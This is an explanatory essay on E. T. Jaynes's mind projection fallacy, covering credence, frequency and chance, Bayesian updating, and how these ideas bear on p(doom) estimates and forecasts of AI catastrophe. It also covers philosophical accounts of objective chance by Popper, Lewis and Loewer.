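# The mind projection fallacy in debates about uncertain technological futures

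## What people mean when they call the future uncertain

The mind projection fallacy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes named, is the error of treating something that exists only in a mind, such as an idea or a state of ignorance, as a property of the world. People can make this error about the past and the present, but they have more opportunity to make it about the future, because nobody can yet check most of what they say about it. Arguments over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are a current example. Some people expect AI to end in catastrophe and others find the idea absurd. Nearly everyone involved will grant that the outcome is uncertain, but what they mean by "uncertain" is less obvious than it sounds.

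In conversation, people use "I don't know whether it will happen", "nobody knows whether it will happen" and "it is uncertain whether it will happen" almost interchangeably. But "I don't know" describes the speaker, and it stops being true once the speaker finds out. "Nobody knows" describes everyone, and it is false if even one person knows. "It is uncertain" mentions no person and has the same grammar as "it is raining", so a listener can easily hear it as a description of the event itself.

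Suppose a student has taken an exam but hasn't yet opened the letter with her result. If she says "It's uncertain whether I passed," no one would correct her, but this is a loose way of saying "I don't know whether I passed." The result is already settled, and the examiner knows it. Opening the letter will tell her the result without changing it.

"Uncertain" is less clear when applied to a future event, because there may not yet be a fact to know. Someone who calls next year's election uncertain could mean that people lack the information to predict it, or that the result is not yet settled, so that even complete knowledge of the present would not reveal it. People can support the first claim just by recognizing their own ignorance, but the second needs an argument about how the world works.

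### Credence, frequency and chance

The word "probability" is similarly ambiguous. The Routledge encyclopedia entry (1998) advises against looking for a single meaning and lists five related concepts. Three are enough for what follows.

A *credence* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes a claim, given what that person knows. A football fan might have a credence of 0.7 that the home side will win on Saturday, while another fan, who has heard that the goalkeeper is injured, might have a credence of 0.5. Neither fan need be mistaken. A credence always belongs to somebody, but it still has to follow rules. On the subjectivist view of probability, as *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability* describes it, a rational person's degrees of belief must at least obey the axioms of probability, so the fan who gives 0.7 to a home win must give 0.3 to all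 other results combined.

A *frequency* is the share of cases in which something happens. If the 8.15 train arrived late on 30 of the last 200 working days, the frequency of lateness is 0.15, and anyone with the station's records will get the same number. But the frequency depends on which cases are counted. It may be twice as high on winter Mondays, and a passenger on a Monday in January cannot tell from the records which frequency to use.

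A *chance* is a probability supposed to belong to the physical world, regardless of what anyone knows. Philosophers also call it a propensity, meaning a physical disposition to produce certain kinds of outcomes. Routledge's example is a radioactive atom that may decay in the next minute. Many household smoke detectors contain such atoms. On the usual reading of the physics, each atom has a definite chance of decaying in that minute, and would have had the same chance if nobody had ever discovered radioactivity. How far chance extends beyond atoms, and whether it exists at all, is disputed.

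Frequency, credence and chance can all bear on one case and give different numbers. Suppose 70 per cent of candidates passed the exam last year, which is a frequency. The candidate with the unopened letter, who left a question blank, has a credence of 0.5 that she passed. The examiner, who knows the result, has a credence of 1 or 0. Chance no longer applies, because the result already exists. "The probability that she passed is 50 per cent" therefore makes sense only as a description of her information.

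### How evidence moves a credence

Much of what people say about the future has an "if" in it. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another is true, and a *conditional forecast* is a conditional credence about the future. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, defines a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The median expert gave AI a 2 per cent probability of causing such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10 per cent probability if it is rapid.

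An expert can accept both figures without taking a view on how fast AI will progress. Suppose she considers only these two scenarios and gives rapid progress a credence of one in four. Her overall credence in the catastrophe is then 4 per cent, a quarter of 10 per cent plus three quarters of 2 per cent. A newspaper could correctly report her view as 2, 4 or 10 per cent, provided it also stated any supposition behind the figure.

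It matters which way round the supposition goes. Most people with malaria have a fever, but most people with a fever do not have malaria. Bayes' theorem, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, connects the two directions, and so tells a person how far a piece of evidence should move a credence. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the credence in it divided by the credence in its denial, so that a credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, and 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. The theorem then reads:

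new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The candidate notices that her envelope is thick. She knows that the exam board sends thick envelopes to 80 per cent of those who pass, because it includes enrolment forms, and to 20 per cent of those who fail. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. Her odds of having passed rise from 1:1 to 4:1, and her credence rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

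Her father started out more pessimistic, at odds of 1 to 9. The same envelope raises his odds to 4 to 9, a credence of about 0.31. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, by the same factor, and they still disagree. Her brother believes that the board sends everybody a thick envelope, so for him the likelihood ratio is 1 and his odds do not change. The contents of the envelope are the same throughout, but people can disagree about them because they started with different odds or because they read the evidence differently. Bayes' theorem does not determine which starting odds are right. Some Bayesians hold that people with the same information should start with the same odds, while others allow for personal variation.

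### Why claims about advanced AI are hard to test

In these terms, a good test is an observation that one side expects and the other does not, so that its likelihood ratio is far from 1. Many claims about AI have such tests. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict the best AI model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. They expected 12.7 per cent, but about a year later the result was 50.3 per cent (Grey and Segerie, 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum*).

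No comparable test exists for the claim that advanced AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity, or for the claim that it won't, partly because the event would be unprecedented. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find no historical precedents or even close analogies from which to draw inferences. Without past cases, there is no frequency to calculate. A sceptic can list earlier technologies, none of which ended humanity, and a worrier can list species that fared badly once a more capable one arrived. These lists support opposite conclusions, and much of the disagreement is about which one to use.

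People also define terms such as "catastrophe" differently, so some apparent disagreements about the future are disagreements about what a word means. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in financial losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute set its threshold for a catastrophe at the deaths of a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, and put its question about 100 billion dollars of damage under "smaller-scale" harm. A question in a widely cited 2023 survey of AI researchers was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and people can interpret "disempowerment" very differently.

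The observation that would settle a forecast can also come too late to learn from. People can investigate most failures and do better next time, but Grey and Segerie point out that learning from an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity never recovers, is impossible by definition. Growiec and Prettner note that users of Metaculus, a forecasting competition website, can safely predict that humanity will survive, because their points won't matter if everybody is dead. Sceptics face a milder version of the same difficulty. A quiet year is weak evidence against a catastrophe in the 2040s, because someone who fears one then expected a quiet year too. Even a quiet century would not refute someone whose credence in catastrophe was 10 per cent, since she thought survival was nine times as likely. Judging whether she assigns probabilities well requires many of her forecasts, on questions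 that get answered.

Finally, what people do changes the outcome. A weather forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but a forecast of AI catastrophe may lead governments and companies to act. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before one could kill a tenth of humanity. Growiec and Prettner hold that the chances of giving a powerful AI goals compatible with human flourishing depend greatly on how much people invest in safety research today. If a warning succeeds, the evidence that would have confirmed it never appears, so both the people who gave the warning and those who dismissed it can claim they were right.

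Experiments on present systems, the record of past forecasts and arguments about incentives can still be evidence, because their likelihood ratios can differ from 1. But people disagree about how far the ratios are from 1, and no single observation available now would force them to agree.

### The figure called p(doom)

People who follow AI often sum up their view of the future in one number, *P(doom)*, an informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Grey and Segerie define it as a subjective probability and add that there is no standard method for calculating it. Many people who give a figure don't specify a time period, and people differ on what counts as "doom".

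Growiec and Prettner take the number apart into four steps. Let p₁ be the probability that transformative AI arrives within some chosen period, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Let p₂ be the probability that such an AI, once it exists, takes over the important decisions; p₃ the probability that, having taken over, it has goals at odds with human flourishing; and p₄ the probability that an AI with good goals at first cannot correct them when circumstances change. Then

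p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The formula adds the probabilities of two routes to disaster, bad goals from the start and goals that go bad later. It shows that different beliefs can produce nearly the same figure. If all four probabilities are 0.5, the result is about 19 per cent. If transformative AI is certain to arrive, takeover and bad goals each have a probability of 0.3, and p₄ is 0.5, the result is about 20 per cent. Growiec and Prettner chose these values as illustrations, but two people who held them would seem to agree about the risk, even though one gives the technology a 50 per cent chance of arriving and the other has no doubt that it will.

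Published estimates of existential risk from AI vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey's question about extinction or disempowerment gave a median of 5 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers between 0 and 70 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40 and 60 per cent on a nearly identical question for the self-selected audience of an event at Harvard. The individual estimates that Grey and Segerie list range from 0 per cent for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and less than 0.01 per cent for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

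In odds, LeCun's figure is at most about 1 to 10,000 and Yampolskiy's is about 1,000 to 1. If they meant the same event and the same period, which is doubtful, moving one of them to the other's position would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of around ten million. Each figure is a credence, which combines what a person knows with how that person weighs it. Credences are not measurements of the future, so the gap does not show that either man has misread a fact about it, in the way that two different figures for a mountain's height show that at least one is wrong. If the event has a chance of its own, that chance may match nobody's estimate.

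People tend to forget this in public debate. In September 2026, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the number sounds scientific, as though the researcher knew something that others do not. People can mistake such a figure for a measurement of how dangerous the future is. They can also reject it because no such measurement is possible, and conclude that the future is simply uncertain and there is nothing more to say. Both responses treat a fact about people's knowledge as a fact about the world. What goes wrong in an argument when people treat uncertainty as a property of the future?

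## Jaynes's account of the fallacy

When people treat uncertainty as a property of the future, they go from a fact about their own minds, such as "I can't tell which way this will go", to a claim about the world, such as "it could go either way". The claim may be true, but their ignorance isn't evidence for it.

Jaynes named the mind projection fallacy in two conference talks, which he published in 1989 and 1990. Scientists know him best for the principle of maximum entropy, a rule for choosing a probability distribution, which is a list of possibilities with a probability for each. *Honesty in Inference* (2004), a review of his textbook in *American Scientist*, explains that the best distribution under this rule agrees with what a person knows and otherwise leaves the most uncertainty, because it doesn't imply more than the person knows. Jaynes similarly objected that people who commit the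 mind projection fallacy claim more than they know.

### The projector and the screen

In *Clearing Up Mysteries* (1989), Jaynes compared the mind to a film projector. The figures in a film exist only as marks on a small strip, but the audience sees them as objects moving across a large screen. Jaynes thought that people project their private thoughts onto the world in the same way. They suppose that what they imagine is real, or that their own ignorance is a kind of indecision in nature. Unlike a cinema audience, which knows about the projector, people who commit the fallacy don't notice that they are projecting.

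The analogy rests on a distinction between describing the world and describing what somebody knows about it. Jaynes called the first kind of description ontological and the second epistemological, as philosophers do. He wanted physicists to use the laws of physics to describe what causes what, and probability theory to describe what people can infer. For him, a frequency is a property of the world that people can measure, while a probability is a number that somebody assigns to represent a state of knowledge. Whenever Jaynes writes "probability", he therefore means a credence.

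Jaynes used the example of sugar in water. Sugar spreads from areas of high concentration to areas of low concentration, but no force pushes it that way. The water molecules are about equally likely to knock a sugar molecule in any direction, and in a dilute solution the sugar molecules rarely meet. Students who try to calculate the flow directly from the forces therefore get zero, and Jaynes says this has puzzled generations of them.

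Suppose a dish has 300 sugar molecules in its left half and 100 in its right half, and that every minute one in ten of the molecules on each side crosses to the other. In the first minute, 30 cross to the right and 10 to the left, so sugar flows to the right even though molecules on both sides are equally likely to cross. The right half then has 120 molecules, 30 of which have just arrived, so someone who picks one of them should have a credence of 0.25 that it crossed in the last minute. For a molecule on the left, the credence should be 10/280, or about 0.04. The water jostles both molecules in the same way, but the credences differ because the person knows how the sugar was distributed a minute earlier.

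Jaynes did this calculation in general form with Bayes' theorem, and got Einstein's formula for the rate of diffusion in a few lines. He thought other physicists had needed more roundabout methods because they mistook probabilities for physical things. To someone who thinks that way, it seems wrong to change a probability merely because somebody's knowledge has changed.

### Forms A and B

In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes (1990) described how he came to see the error. As an undergraduate, he was taught that identical particles behave differently from distinguishable ones because nobody can tell them apart. The difference in behaviour is real. Suppose two particles can each be in either of two states. If they are distinguishable, like labelled balls, there are four equally probable arrangements, and the particles are in different states in half of them. If they are identical bosons,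 there are only three arrangements, and the particles are in different states in a third of them.

Jaynes objected to the explanation that particles behave as they do because physicists can't tell them apart. He argued that this could be true only if people could move matter by thought. Later, as a graduate student at Berkeley, he heard J. Robert Oppenheimer give the same argument and a dozen more like it, but was too in awe of him to object.

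Physicists can put the point better by saying that nothing distinguishes two identical particles, so swapping them leaves everything the same. This claim describes the particles without referring to anyone's ability to tell them apart. Jaynes's example therefore counts against a careless way of teaching the physics, but not against the physics itself.

Arguments of this kind vaguely troubled Jaynes for forty years. A year at St John's College, Cambridge, started him on a new line of thought, and in late 1987 he realized, in what he called a "sudden flash of understanding", that they all contained the same mistake. He thought it had taken him so long to see this because the mistake had no name.

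Jaynes distinguished two forms of it. He wrote form A like this:

(My own imagination) → (Real property of Nature)

His oldest example was the gods of the weather and the sea. People who knew no physics, but were aware of their own intentions, asked who was causing a storm and invented gods as the answer. Jaynes valued imagination, and thought that conceiving the right hypothesis was the highest form of creativity. He listed Copernicus, Darwin and Einstein among his heroes for doing so. But scientists treat what they invent as a guess, and are prepared to test and reject a hundred guesses to find a good one. Someone commits form A by treating a guess as established without testing it.

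Form B concerns ignorance:

(My own ignorance) → (Nature is indeterminate)

In form B, people admit that they don't know something but treat their ignorance as a property of nature. Jaynes traced this form to quantum theory, whose standard interpretation he rejected, and also found it throughout statistics. Statisticians speak of random data as if randomness were a property like mass or length, and some devise tests for it. Jaynes held that there can no more be a test for randomness than for ugliness. He pointed out that one could write a hundred computer programs that set the time of each event from the times of earlier events by some complicated rule, and whose output shows no sign of a pattern. Someone who saw only the output would have almost no hope of discovering the rule, and would commit form B if she concluded that there was none.

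Jaynes is right that data alone can't prove that an event has no cause. But failing to find a cause doesn't prove that there is a hidden one either, and someone who is sure of one merely because they assume everything must have a cause is close to form A. Statistical tests can't show that data contain no pattern, but they can show that data contain one, a use that Jaynes's comparison with ugliness obscures.

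Jaynes gave another example in the chapter on sampling in his textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*. The US government had once drawn numbers from a bowl on television to decide the order in which young men would be called up for military service. A critic complained that the draw was unfair because nobody had shaken the bowl enough to make it truly random. Jaynes asked to whom it was unfair. The critic could only have answered "to those whose numbers are on top; I don't know who they are", and that would still be true after any amount of shaking. According to Jaynes, shaking only prevents anyone from influencing the result on purpose. His reply depends on nobody knowing the order in which the numbers went into the bowl. Anyone who knew it could name the men most at risk, and would have a reason to ask for more shaking. But that reason would still concern what people know, because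 shaking doesn't give the numbers a new property called randomness.

### States and distributions

The fallacy can also lead a capable person to ask the wrong question, and Jaynes thought this had happened to the mathematician Mark Kac. In lectures from 1956, Kac discussed the Boltzmann equation, which physicists use to calculate how the positions and speeds of the molecules in a gas change over time. In a simplified model, he found that he could derive an equation of this kind only if the probability distribution for all the molecules together was "factorized", meaning that the probability of the whole arrangement is the product of the separate probabilities for each molecule. Learning where one molecule is then gives no information about where the others are. Kac wondered why nature would prepare such a strange distribution at the start.

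Jaynes told Kac, "Nature does not prepare distributions, factorized or otherwise; she prepares states." Kac thought he was joking. Jaynes meant that the gas starts in one definite state, with every molecule in a particular place and moving at a particular speed. The distribution describes the physicist's incomplete information about that state, so there is no need to explain why nature chose it. It is useful, though, to ask what information the physicist leaves out by assuming that the molecules' positions are unrelated. Once molecules interact, knowing where one is gives some information about where the others are. Jaynes argued that a factorized distribution therefore can't correctly predict how the gas's pressure depends on its volume and temperature, and that one that accounts for the interactions does better.

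Jaynes concluded that probability distributions are not factually right or wrong, but that some make better predictions than others because they contain more relevant information. Suppose someone calculates a probability of 0.46 that at least eight of ten trials will succeed, and then only three of the first six do. Even four more successes would make only seven, so the probability falls to 0. But 0.46 was still a good answer for someone who had not yet seen any of the trials.

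Critics can still fault a probability for being based on a false premise, such as the candidate's brother's belief that the exam board sends everybody a thick envelope. They can also fault it for bad arithmetic or for ignoring evidence the person has. But if Jaynes is right, they can't compare it with a true probability that is a property of the event itself.

### Eight calls in four hours

If probabilities described physical influences, they would have to follow the direction of time, because causes come before their effects. Some physicists have assumed that probabilities do follow it. The textbook quotes a 1979 exposition of statistical mechanics in which Penrose took it as an axiom that probabilities for the present can depend only on what happened earlier. Jaynes thought the philosopher Karl Popper, who understood probabilities as propensities, had made a similar mistake.

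In a simple example, an urn contains one red ball and one white ball, and someone draws both, one after the other, without showing them. An onlooker has a credence of 0.5 that the first ball was red. If she then learns that the second was red, she can be certain that the first was white. Her credence changes because she has learned the result of the second draw, even though that draw had no effect on the first.

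Jaynes's fuller demonstration concerns events that happen at a steady average rate of λ per hour, such as calls to a helpline. He assumed that, for someone who knows λ, the probability of a call in a very short time dt is λdt, and that learning about calls at other times does not change that probability.

Begin with the probability h(t) that no call comes before time t. For the line to stay silent a moment longer, until t + dt, it must be silent up to t and then silent for the extra moment. So

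h(t + dt) = h(t) × (1 − λdt)

This means h shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size. Since h is 1 at the start, h(t) = e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718.

Next, take the probability of exactly n calls at n particular moments. It is e^(−λt), for the silences in between, multiplied by λdt for each call. Adding this up over all the moments at which the calls could have come, in order, gives

P(n calls in time t, given λ) = e^(−λt) × (λt)^n / n!

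This formula is the Poisson distribution. (The expression n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1.)

If n₁ is the number of calls up to time t₁, and n₂ is the total up to a later time t₂, then n₂ − n₁ follows a Poisson distribution for the remaining time, t₂ − t₁. A prediction of n₂ from n₁ therefore depends on λ.

Someone who knows n₂ and wants to infer n₁ is reasoning backwards. She needs the probability of n₁ calls in the first part and n₂ − n₁ in the rest, divided by the probability of n₂ calls in all. When she writes this out, the number of factors of λ above the line is n₁ + (n₂ − n₁), which is n₂, the same as below it, so they cancel. The powers of e cancel too, because the two parts add up to the whole period. What remains is

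P(n₁, given n₂) = n₂! / (n₁! (n₂ − n₁)!) × (t₁/t₂)^n₁ × (1 − t₁/t₂)^(n₂ − n₁)

This is the binomial distribution that would apply if each of the n₂ calls independently had probability t₁/t₂ of falling in the first part. The formula no longer contains the rate.

Suppose the helpline received 8 calls in 4 hours. The first hour is a quarter of the period, so the expected number of calls in it is a quarter of 8, or 2. The probability of exactly 2 is about 0.31. These answers are the same for every value of λ, but the forward prediction varies greatly with λ.

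| Average rate, λ | Expected total after 4 hours, given 2 calls in the first hour | Expected calls in the first hour, given 8 in 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per hour | 5 | 2 |
| 2 per hour | 8 | 2 |
| 5 per hour | 17 | 2 |

At a rate of 5 per hour, a total of only 8 calls would be surprising. But given that it happened, the rate has nothing to add about how the 8 calls were spread over the period. Not knowing the rate makes no difference to the backward inference either, though it makes the forward prediction less precise. (Jaynes's formula for the forward prediction with an unknown rate contains a slip. It uses what the person believed about the rate before counting n₁, when the count itself should have changed that belief. The backward result doesn't depend on this formula.)

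Knowing the total number of calls can be more useful than knowing the rate. If the rate is 2 calls per hour, someone who knows only the rate will guess 2 calls for the first hour of every four-hour period, and over many periods her average squared error will be 2. Someone who knows only the total for each period will guess a quarter of it, and his average squared error will be 1.5. Yet on the usual physical picture, the rate governs when the calls come, and the total has no effect on their timing and can't be known until the period is over.

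The example shows that logical dependence is different from physical causation. Learning about one event can change what a person should believe about an earlier or later one, even if neither affected the other. Jaynes also gave everyday examples, such as inferring clouds overhead from the sound of raindrops on his window, though the sound doesn't cause the clouds. Anyone who treats every conditional probability as a measure of physical influence will get such cases wrong.

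Jaynes's derivation doesn't prove that there are no chances, and his sharper remarks about propensities go beyond what it establishes. Someone who believes that λ is a real physical tendency for events to happen at a certain rate can accept every line of the derivation. She need only say that some probabilities are chances and others, such as the probability of n₁ given n₂, are credences worked out from them. Jaynes conceded as much in his textbook, where he wrote that logical inference is useful "whether or not a propensity exists", and that the hypothesis that one exists can be tested like any other.

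The answer of 2 calls also depends on Jaynes's assumption about the world that the rate, whatever it is, stays the same throughout the period. If the helpline has a morning rush, the first hour probably brought more than 2 of the 8 calls.

### Why Jaynes welcomed a failed prediction

Suppose the helpline's records turn up and show that at least 7 of the 8 calls came in the first hour. With a constant rate, the probability of that is about 1 in 2,600. Jaynes argued that the method is most useful when a prediction fails this badly, and he compared people who reject the calculation at this point to someone "disconnecting a fire alarm because that annoying bell keeps ringing". The calculation gave the best prediction available from the information that went into it, so the likely explanation for the failure is that the information left something out, in this case the early rush of calls.

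This attitude makes sense only to someone who distinguishes a description of the world from a description of what somebody knows. If a probability were meant to describe the world, a failed prediction would show that the description was false and should be discarded, but if it describes what somebody knows, the failure shows the limits of that knowledge. Jaynes said that people learn new things about the world only when their predictions fail. This is an exaggeration, since a bold prediction that comes true can also teach them a lot.

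A result strongly suggests that a calculation missed something only if the calculation gave that result a very low probability. If someone gives an event a credence of 0.1 and it happens, she has some reason to wonder what she missed, but events reasonably given that credence should happen about one time in ten.

In the 1990 paper, Jaynes complained that AI researchers were ignoring Bayesian methods, and predicted that their results would always be trivial and often wrong until they saw their error. Researchers did later take up probability on a large scale, and a language model works by assigning probabilities to possible next words. But most of today's AI systems do not reason by Bayes' theorem in the way he had in mind, and their results are far from trivial. By his own standard, this failed prediction is a reason to ask what he didn't know about how machines could learn.

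### Beyond physics

Most of Jaynes's examples came from physics and statistics, though he believed that people make the error wherever they try to think. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, extended the idea in two essays from 2008. *Mind Projection Fallacy* begins with the covers of old science-fiction magazines, on which a monster from another planet carries off a woman in a torn dress. A creature with a different evolutionary history would be unlikely to find a human woman attractive. Yudkowsky suggests that the artists, probably without reasoning about the question, treated attractiveness as a property of the woman alone, like her height, that would work on any observer, when it also depends on who is looking.

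The Scottish philosopher David Hume had described the same habit in the eighteenth century. He wrote that the mind has "a great propensity to spread itself on external objects", though his main example was the idea that causes make their effects necessary.

In Yudkowsky's example, the wording is harmless by itself. People who call a soup delicious usually mean that they like it, which causes no problems among friends with similar tastes. They go wrong if they draw a conclusion that would follow only if deliciousness were a property of the soup, such as that a visitor who dislikes it must have something wrong with his tongue. Similarly, an exam candidate can harmlessly say "It is uncertain whether I passed" unless she goes on to infer that the examiner can't know the result.

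The companion essay, Yudkowsky's *Probability is in the Mind*, returns to probability with the example of a coin. Someone tells you that the coin is biased, but not which way or how strongly. You toss it and cover it with your hand. Yudkowsky, following Jaynes, puts the probability of heads at 0.5, because you have no more reason to expect heads than tails. An opposing answer is that the probability can be anything except 0.5, because 0.5 would mean that the coin tends to land heads as often as tails, and you know that it doesn't.

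The disagreement disappears once each party says what it means by "probability". If it means the frequency of heads in many tosses, 0.5 is the one value you can rule out. If it means your credence about the covered coin, 0.5 is the only value that treats the two sides alike. Suppose you then learn that the coin lands on one side 80 per cent of the time, but not which side. Your credence in heads stays at 0.5. If you then lift your hand and see heads, you have some evidence about which side the bias favours, so your credence that the next toss will also be heads should rise to 0.68, even though the coin's bias has not changed.

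People with different information will have different credences about the same coin toss. Yudkowsky imagines a robot with sharp eyes and a good knowledge of physics, which watches a coin-tossing machine get ready and predicts the result with 90 per cent accuracy. A person standing next to it can do no better than 50 per cent. Yudkowsky denies that either figure is the real probability, because each reflects the partial information of the observer and is not a property of the coin.

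He adds a card puzzle that is hard to solve without this idea. You draw two cards from four: the ace and the two of hearts, and the ace and the two of spades. A friend asks whether you have at least one ace, and you say yes. Of the six possible hands, this rules out only the pair of twos. One of the remaining five is a pair of aces, so your friend's credence that you have both aces should be 1/5. If she had asked instead whether you have the ace of spades, or whether you have the ace of hearts, a yes would have left three possible hands, and her credence should be 1/3.

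The figures differ because they describe what your friend has learned, and a yes to one question rules out different hands from a yes to the other. The difference looks like a contradiction because anyone with at least one ace must have the ace of spades or the ace of hearts. It would be a contradiction if the probability belonged to the cards, since the same hand would then have two different probabilities of being a pair.

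More than a decade before Yudkowsky wrote these essays, Jaynes tested whether a biased coin has a probability of its own. The statistician Harald Cramér had written that the probabilities of a die's faces are physical constants of the die, to be determined by experience like its size and weight. In *Physics of "Random Experiments"* (1994), a draft chapter of his textbook, Jaynes described experiments with a small pickle jar's metal lid, which is heavier on one side than on the other. He called the inside of the lid heads, threw it about six feet up and let it land on his linoleum kitchen floor. When he gave it a twist that kept heads uppermost in flight, it landed heads in 99 of 100 throws. The same twist with tails uppermost gave no heads in 50 throws. Spinning the lid on its edge gave no heads in 100 throws, and tumbling it end over end gave 54 in 100.

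The frequency of heads is therefore not a property of the lid alone. Popper could reply that he never said it was, since he attributed propensities to the whole arrangement, meaning the object and the way it is tossed. But with a coin or a lid, describing the arrangement in more detail leaves less for a propensity to explain. Someone who knew the exact twist, height and floor could calculate how the lid would land, and would have a credence close to 1 or 0. Radioactive atoms are a harder case for Jaynes, because no one has found a detail of an atom, comparable to the twist of the lid, from which a physicist could predict when it will decay.

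## Whether some uncertainty is in the world after all

Radioactive decay is the strongest reason to think that Jaynes was wrong about some probabilities. An atom of tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, has about a 5.5 per cent chance of decaying within a year, regardless of who made it or where it is. Out of a million such atoms, about 55,000 will decay in that time. An atom that has lasted fifty years is no more likely to decay next year than one made this morning. A passenger might find that the 8.15 train is late more often on winter Mondays, but physicists have found no similar pattern that helps predict when a tritium atom will decay.

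Jaynes could accept all of this, because he agreed that a frequency is a property of the world. He would object only to the step from "physicists can't find what makes one atom decay before another" to "nothing does", which is form B, taking one's ignorance for indeterminacy in nature. But people who believe in chance have better arguments than this inference.

### Propensities and the Principal Principle

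In the 1950s, Karl Popper proposed that some probabilities are propensities, which belong to the conditions that produce an event. If exactly the same conditions always produce the same result, the propensity for that result is 1. If the results vary, each has a propensity between 0 and 1, and the world is not fully deterministic. A single atom can have a propensity to decay, even though it has no frequency of its own, and this propensity is supposed to explain why large numbers of atoms decay at a steady rate.

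Critics complain that this only gives the steady rate a new name. The philosopher Ronald Giere answered that physicists can't define electric charge in terms of anything more basic either, and know it only by its effects. Paul Humphreys raised a more technical objection in 1985, that causes act forwards in time while Bayes' theorem lets us reverse any conditional probability. If the first ball drawn from an urn affects the second, there may be a propensity for the second to be red given the colour of the first, but hardly one for the first to be red given the colour of the second. Popper's defenders can reply that only the forward probabilities are propensities and that people infer the others from them.

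David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), offered a way to believe in both chance and credence. Lewis counted himself a subjectivist, but thought that science needs chance as well, and set out how the two are related in what he called the Principal Principle:

C(A | X and E) = x

Here A is a claim, such as "the coin will land heads", and X is the claim that the chance of A at a given time is x. C is the credence function of a reasonable person before she has any evidence, and E is whatever evidence she has at that time, provided it is "admissible". So someone who is sure that the chance of heads is 0.5 and has only admissible evidence should have a credence of 0.5 in heads.

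Admissible evidence should change a person's credence in an outcome only by changing what they believe about its chance. Lewis imagines a coin with an off-centre weight that has landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses. These facts are admissible evidence, and they are a good reason to doubt that the chance of heads is 0.5. But someone who remains certain that it is 0.5 should keep a credence of 0.5 in heads on the next toss. A reliable witness's report of how the coin landed is inadmissible evidence. After hearing from her that it landed heads, a person should have a credence close to 1 in heads, while still believing that the chance just before the toss was 0.5.

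In Lewis's worked example, a person isn't sure what the chance is. She has a credence of 0.27 that the chance of heads is 50 per cent, 0.22 that it is 35 per cent, and 0.51 that it is 80 per cent. Her credence in heads should be the average of these chances, weighted by how strongly she believes in each:

(0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.62

She has a credence of 0.62 in heads even though she is certain that the chance is not 62 per cent. The Principal Principle lets us derive a credence from beliefs about chance, but we cannot derive those beliefs from the credence. Anyone who took her "62 per cent" for a property of the coin would attribute to it a chance that she has ruled out.

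Lewis held that chance changes when the situation changes, whether or not anyone notices. He describes someone who enters a labyrinth at 11.00 and chooses each turn by tossing a coin. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42 per cent at the start, 26 per cent at 11.30 after she has strayed, and 78 per cent at 11.45. If she has no map, her credence may not follow these changes.

None of this shows that chances exist. Lewis wrote, "Like it or not, we have this concept," but people have had concepts of many things that turned out not to exist. Inferring the thing from the concept would be form A. His other argument, that scientists can't do without chance, is better, though its strength depends on what physics requires.

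### Chance in a deterministic world

In *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, Loewer (2004) calls quantum mechanics and statistical mechanics the two most important theories in fundamental physics to posit objective probabilities. The second is surprising because statistical mechanics explains the behaviour of heat by the motion of molecules, and in its classical form those molecules obey deterministic laws. Yet physicists use it to calculate that an ice cube in warm water will almost certainly melt. The cube would grow only if its molecules and the water's started in an extraordinarily rare arrangement.

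Loewer explains how there could be chances even if the starting arrangement of molecules determines what the ice will do. He develops Lewis's later idea that laws and chances both belong to the best summary of everything that happens in the world, the one that combines simplicity with the most information. A complete list of molecules would be informative but far too long. A few deterministic laws plus a probability for each kind of starting arrangement would be a much better summary, and on this view, probabilities that belong to the best summary are chances.

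Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, argues that Lewis's original account doesn't allow chances between 0 and 1 in a deterministic world. Lewis treated facts about the past as admissible. But in a deterministic world, someone who knew the laws and every molecule's position and velocity could work out for certain whether the ice would melt, so she couldn't also match her credence to a chance slightly below 1. A believer in deterministic chance can avoid this conflict by calling such detailed knowledge inadmissible, but Meacham points out that philosophers don't agree on what is admissible. And a chance that people should ignore once they learn enough about the present looks a lot like a credence for people with limited information.

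Jaynes took that view of statistical mechanics. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a physical system fit what an experimenter controls or observes, and he held that a system does not have one true entropy. If Mr A controls some properties of a gas and Mr B can secretly manipulate one more, Mr B can lower the entropy that Mr A calculates, and Mr A will think he has seen a violation of the second law of thermodynamics. Each has calculated correctly from the properties he took into account.

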